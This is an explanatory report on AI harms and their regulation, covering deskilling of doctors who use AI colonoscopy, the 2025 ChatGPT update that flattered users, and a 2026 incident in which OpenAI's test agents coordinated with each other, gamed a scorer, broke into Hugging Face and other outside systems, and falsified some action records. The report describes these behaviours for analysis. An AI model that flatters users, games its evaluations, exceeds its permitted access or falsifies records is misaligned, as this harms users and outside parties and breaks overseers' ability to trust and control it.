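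Once a device is on the market, American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too. A polyp missed on a day without AI would not trigger any of these reports, because the device was off and the patient seemed well. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but no general rule requires anyone to measure how doctors perform without the devices.

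The EU requires more systematic monitoring of medical devices after they go on sale. Under its Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must have a plan for collecting evidence throughout a product's life, including complaints and published research. They must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports. A manufacturer would therefore have to consider a study like the Polish one, but would not have to run its own. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, and requires designs that help users stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The EU has since postponed these duties.

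In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Its questions covered changes in performance over time and how clinicians interact with the software, which could include effects on their skills. The consultation did not create new requirements.

### Practising without the AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off and track doctors' results separately with and without it. Barkun and colleagues recommend that early-career doctors train both with and without AI. But Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", and nobody has shown how much unaided practice would be enough to prevent it.

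Practicing without AI on real patients puts some of them at risk. Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off for one in ten. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, about four patients a year will go home with adenomas that the doctor would have found with AI. Simulation avoids this risk but takes staff time, and doctors who know they are being tested may search more carefully than usual.

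Checking individual doctors would also be slow. Reliably detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent takes roughly 820 unaided examinations in each period, and this doctor would need more than 16 years to do the second 820. Hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors and record detection rates before they install the software.

The VA could do this fairly easily. It has bought the devices for all of its facilities, which together perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, and it already has detection rates from before the rollout. Turning the AI off for a random 1 per cent would provide 2,400 unaided examinations a year, enough to detect a network-wide decline as large as the Polish one. The VA measured a gain of about 4 percentage points with the AI, so doctors would miss adenomas in roughly 100 more patients a year.

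## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. The company had first tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, many for personal advice.

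### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Its release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem OpenAI published on 2 May. Complaints started at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying because they encouraged users' anger or urged them to act on impulse.

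By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back the April update, which staff called HH, to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

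HH was therefore in use for less than a week, while GPT-4o flattered people for much longer. Many accounts conflate the two. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his suicide, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH came out.

### Training on several reward signals

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, then trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI's software scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

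The score combines several reward signals, which may separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answers score highest when the signals conflict. For HH, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

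Suppose the user with the cereal cafe could get one of two answers. The candid one advises testing the idea on a market stall before renting premises. The flattering one calls it bold and original. The existing signals give the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6, but users would rate them 3 and 9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings, then

total score = (1 − *w*) × existing score + *w* × user rating.

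| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The preferred answer changes once *w* passes 0.25, although neither answer has changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good. The table also shows how changes that look harmless can add up. If three changes each effectively add 0.1 to the weight, a developer who tests them one at a time will find the candid answer well ahead every time, but together they add 0.3, which is enough to put the flattering answer ahead.

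OpenAI thinks something like this happened. HH combined the new signal with changes to ChatGPT's memory and training data. Each of these had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI wrote that together they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

### Why the trials looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions on topics such as maths, coding and general chat. None of these offline tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked whether malicious users could get harmful help from the model, so they were unlikely to catch it flattering ordinary users.

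The company then ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. It compared their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. HH did best of the candidates, and users were more likely to come back to it daily. But the test was hardly an independent check, because it rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. In the example above, switching to the flattering answer would raise the average rating from 3 to 9, which would count as a success in the test.

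Testers noticed the problem simply by talking to the model. OpenAI says that some of them found its behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the over-the-top validation and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

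The decision to release looks worse if the testers named the fault than if they reported only a vague unease. Managers cannot block every update that somebody dislikes, and vague unease is hard to weigh against a successful trial. But if the testers identified sycophancy, OpenAI could have written a rough test for it in a few days. Its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022, and OpenAI's own published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy.

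### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release, relying on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

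The promise about testers addresses the actual mistake most directly, but it will work only if managers are willing to give up growth. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept its word. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested nominally the same OpenAI model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

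### Are users' ratings to blame?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training from human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

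On a test of social advice, for example, the model OLMo 3 went from 52.9 per cent before instruction training to 83.9 per cent after it, and then to 87.9 per cent after preference training. In instruction training, a model imitates example answers that developers choose. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices may deserve more of the blame than users' tastes.

This does not refute OpenAI's account of HH, because the small models learned from fixed sets of preferences rather than the clicks of hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI was explaining why one version flattered more than the last. But the study suggests that a good deal of sycophancy would remain without the thumbs-up signal, and GG's behaviour is consistent with that.

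### Sycophancy in later models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

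Most studies test a model through its developer interface, which lets programmers send thousands of questions automatically. Ordinary users reach it through a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares 57,000 responses collected through both routes from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with the odds of sycophancy up to 7.56 times as high. At that highest ratio, a model that softened its criticism in 20 per cent of answers through the developer interface would do so in about 65 per cent on the website.

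The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek absolved both sides of the same quarrel in 43 per cent of cases on its website but in 82.3 per cent through the developer interface. Kirgis and colleagues earlier found that GPT-4o also behaved worse through the developer interface. So a model's behaviour through one route is a poor guide to its behaviour through the other, which may be better or worse.

Some of the measured sycophancy may just be politeness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to sound more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions, and the usual measures rated the new versions as more sycophantic. It is harder to defend a model that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, because it could be polite to each without contradicting itself.

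GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, validated users less. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI system played a user drifting into delusion. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back.

### What flattery does to people

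To measure the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Some got a sycophantic version and the rest got one that could disagree with them. After a single conversation, the first group were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more. In a related experiment, telling people that the words came from an AI did not reduce the effect.

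*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic model every other day rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. The difference was small, and the people who talked to the sycophantic model spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled models, and 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

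Over the three weeks, the people who used the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it. This complicates OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because flattery may keep people satisfied for a long time.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people faced a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or choosing investments, and said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI model before deciding. The model offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the model finished 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI help. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the model to push people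 further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take the flattery into account and use the information that comes with it. When the researchers made the model even more sycophantic, people found it less useful. The researchers also sent the opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Cheng compared participants with people who used a franker AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with people who used none, so sycophantic advice could be worse than honest advice and still better than nothing. The subject matter also differs. In an investment task the model can supply facts the person lacks, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. Neither kind of study provides much evidence about the rare user who is close to a breakdown.

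### Delusions and suicides

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and another man that he had discovered mathematics that could break the internet.

Reporters' cases cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause. In an earlier study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst social and mental outcomes on average, but people who are already unhappy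 may use it more.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer models on transcripts from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In *DelusionEval*, each model wrote the next reply at 589 points in these conversations. Every model encouraged delusions less often than the original chatbot had, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if the model had not improved. They warn that rates remain high. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models, encouraged delusions more when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

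### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and, at the end, had helped him with a suicide method. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's protections.

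By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the claimants, announced three more lawsuits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A California court is handling many of the cases together.

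Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more followed: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, read the complaints, which share lawyers and long passages of text. The main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice. They present sycophancy as a deliberate way to build dependence and keep people using the product. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. (California's suit of November 2026 concerns a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents.)

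OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take a break, and in August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It said no system can be perfect and asked for industry-wide rules.

The plaintiffs still have to prove all this. OpenAI has already acknowledged that HH was sycophantic, that no release test checked for sycophancy, and that the company released it despite some testers' doubts. Those facts do not establish that OpenAI meant to make people dependent, and they provide little evidence about deaths linked to other versions of the model.

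### What a claimant has to prove

Lawsuits can give companies a financial reason to look for faults that no regulator has thought to ask about, such as sycophancy in early 2025, because companies that lose must pay for the harm their products cause. This works only if people with valid claims can win.

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury by that failure. American claimants can also argue that a product was defectively designed or came without a proper warning, and in many states they can then win without proving carelessness. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit of this type over the suicide of a 14-year-old to proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The company later settled, so no jury decided the case.

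It may not be hard to show that OpenAI should have known of the danger. A researcher described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, before HH, Altman passed on to his staff strange emails from users who believed ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them.

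Causation will be harder to prove, because suicide usually has several causes and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's decision to die. A claimant has to argue that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and OpenAI can point to an earlier illness or to the times its chatbot suggested a crisis line. The causal link is weaker still when a user harms somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

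The states have an easier task in this respect. Under consumer protection law, they generally need to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety, not what caused any particular death.

Even when claimants win, liability does nothing about harm too slight for anyone to sue over, such as millions of users becoming slightly less satisfied with their friends. It can also punish companies for candour, because OpenAI's post-mortem is now useful to the lawyers suing it.

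### Europe's new rule for defective software

The European Union is making some claims easier through a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. Under the 1985 law it replaces, people disagreed over whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

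A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut this. Manufacturers also remain responsible for the updates they control, so they cannot defend a bad update by saying that the original product was safe.

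The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health, so a claim could succeed if a future update like HH triggered psychosis in a user. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a user who lost their savings on a cereal cafe could not claim under it. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be weak for sycophancy because researchers have known how to test for it since 2022.

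It is still unclear whether the new directive makes AI companies liable for harm caused by a chatbot's replies. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction between information and products. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's replies are information, and a claimant could answer that the fault was in the software that generated them. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the fault came from an identifiable change in training, as it did with HH.

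The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive for fault-based claims in 2022. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product directive, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system, therefore depend on national law, which varies by country.

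### How insurers are responding

Companies that can be sued usually want insurance, and insurers that expect to pay claims have a reason to inspect the companies they cover. But insurers are wary of AI, largely because one fault can affect every customer at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a €1 million claim. Its expected annual cost is €100 million. If the claims are independent, as house fires mostly are, it will nearly always receive between 80 and 120 a year and can set its prices accordingly. If all the customers rely on the same AI model, and the claims come from a fault in that model, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and €10 billion in the hundredth. The expected cost is the same, but very few insurers could survive that year. The ChatGPT update, known as HH, reached every user within two days.

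Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Others see a business opportunity in covering AI. Since 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London have backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays out when a company's AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such cover could help fund regular testing. It suits a business that deploys a chatbot better than it suits the provider of the underlying model, because the provider's losses could run into billions.

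### The objections to retiring GPT-4o

Lawsuits and bad publicity push a company to withdraw a risky model, but withdrawing it can upset users who have grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back within days. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, users petitioned and protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but with 800 million weekly users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

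Some of these complaints may show the dependence that the lawsuits describe, but people also valued the model for other reasons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT's flattery and found that 9.96 per cent were positive about it and 9.46 per cent expressed serious concern. Some users compared the validation to what a therapist offers, and some had little other support.

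GPT-4o was therefore much harder to withdraw than HH, which people had used for only a few days. Several months' notice would have given attached users time to find help elsewhere, but it would also have left vulnerable users with the riskier model for longer. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by closing the model to new users first.

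## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The people ChatGPT flattered had chosen to use it, but in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test they were in. AI agents use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could hack, and ran them in an environment it had designed to have no internet access. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Over the next few months, Anthropic and Google also admitted that their models had entered outside systems during tests, and more cases involving OpenAI came to light.

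### A test full of impossible tasks

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined its team. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

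Many of the tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began working together on a general method of fooling the scoring program.

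OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A few agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some persuaded agents that were close to running out of time to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the group.

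METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts had said that they were trying to steal the answers. The agents could already produce correct flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

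The score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents pursued the score in ways OpenAI had forbidden. Interaction between agents made the result much worse, because together they reached goals that METR thinks even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, then joined in to help the others. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations. That might explain why they joined so readily, but METR did not investigate the training.

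*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the "production workers" that run Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. By 1 October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. There are no reports of physical injury, and the known financial loss was small.

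Whether the test backfired depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted to find out how dangerous its models were, the test succeeded and the break-in was a side effect. If the aim was to protect people from hacking by AI, the test backfired, because it led to the kind of hacking it was meant to prevent.

### From the break-in to the courts

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts the test, and agents begin to exchange messages |
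| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges that the agents were its own |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report; OpenAI's technical report is out by mid-September |
| 14 October | News breaks that the EU has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information |
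| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the EU is preparing formal cases against both companies |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the break-in, but readers of its announcement did not learn whose agents were responsible until five days later. The agents continued after Hugging Face shut them out. According to OpenAI, they then compromised parts of its own infrastructure and had administrator rights on one of its computer clusters by 19 July.

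*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI clearly did not intend the attack, so foreseeability may decide much of the case. Several facts support the state's claim. OpenAI has said that its agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also escaped a test that month and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. After May, it was no longer reasonable to assume that the agents would stay inside a test, even though nobody could have predicted that the next target would be Hugging Face. OpenAI can still argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

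The European Commission has not confirmed that it will open formal cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Did American law require a report?

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define the term in the same way, with four categories.

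| Category | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No; OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was injured |
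| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the last category could apply, and an incident must meet every part of it.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to deceive the company. METR later found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied were clearly interested in falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of them small experiments. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they considered the automated scorer, never OpenAI's staff, so a lawyer could argue that they were not deceiving OpenAI or evading its monitoring. That argument seems weak, because the scorer belonged to OpenAI and investigators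 depend on the same records.

The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI either, because ExploitGym was designed to make agents hack an assigned target, not to make them falsify records or attack a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model increases risk somewhat, and that an incident with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of mass casualties. But 700 agents jointly attacking a real company is a fairly strong sign of what a more destructive group could do. A state would need detailed information to settle the question, but it would normally get that information from the report that may not be required.

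California officials decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state could still sue, because a company can be liable for harm it had no duty to report. The New York and Illinois laws did not apply in July because they take effect at the start of 2027.

The public might not have learned much more if OpenAI had been legally required to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, give California's deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. If OpenAI discovered the break-in on 13 July, California's ordinary deadline would have been 28 July, a week after OpenAI's public statement, while a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 16 July. The state laws also require little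 more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more.

### Was it a serious incident in Europe?

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results (definition quoted by DLA Piper, 2025).

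The first is death or serious harm to someone's health, which did not happen. Another is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful, it shut the agents out within days. It is less clear whether the remaining two apply.

An incident also qualifies if it breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so the theft of Europeans' personal data might be enough, but Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. The last qualifying result is serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define how much harm is serious, and Hugging Face still has the four repositories that the agents copied, so the copying might not qualify.

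The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which would make the Hugging Face break-in clearly reportable, but the guidance does not bind a court. Fischer and Presta think the definition itself arguably excludes the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The question made no practical difference in that case because OpenAI did notify the AI Office. It matters more for the RubyGems incident, because the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted a report that the Commission considers mandatory.

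A bigger dispute is whether the Act applies to tests at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around a company placing something on the market. The internal model that did most of the damage was never placed on the market.

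The Commission answers that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. According to Faisal, officials also argue that the exemption no longer covers a test once it affects people outside the laboratory. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer only uses it internally.

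The text of the exemption partly supports each side. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. The exemption may also apply differently to the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, tests on it did not come before its release, and the exemption would not obviously cover them.

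The Commission can avoid part of this argument by relying on the duty to assess risks instead of the duty to report incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. The office's questions cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, which is consistent with a focus on risk assessment. The research exemption would still be an obstacle, because it also applies to the duty to assess risks.

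If the Commission wins, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. It gained that power on 2 August, after the break-in, although the underlying duties had applied for a year. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, which is small for a regulator facing companies of this size. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could respond by saying it had shut down that model and switched to another. OpenAI has already deactivated its internal model, which was never on sale.

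### Why American hacking law needs a guilty mind

A person who broke into Hugging Face in the same way could go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Fischer and Presta explain that the law requires proof that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had.

Prosecutors can charge people, such as OpenAI's researchers, but not AI agents. The researchers intended the agents to attack practice targets in a closed environment, and being careless about that environment is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they intended the access, so proof of recklessness would not be enough.

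This is a limited responsibility gap. The agents' reasoning contains statements that would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written them, but the people in charge lacked that intent. The gap would narrow if staff learned that their agents were inside someone else's system and chose to let them continue, because the access would arguably be deliberate from then on. Civil law is also more flexible, because a negligence claim does not require proof that the company wanted the result.

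The intent requirement protects people from prosecution for following a wrong link or running faulty software. But lawmakers wrote it when a break-in this complex needed a human attacker who wanted to get in.

### How long companies waited

Hugging Face detected the July attack and so could announce it. In other cases, the system's owner or the public depended on the AI company to disclose what had happened.

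OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test run by an outside laboratory. It found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

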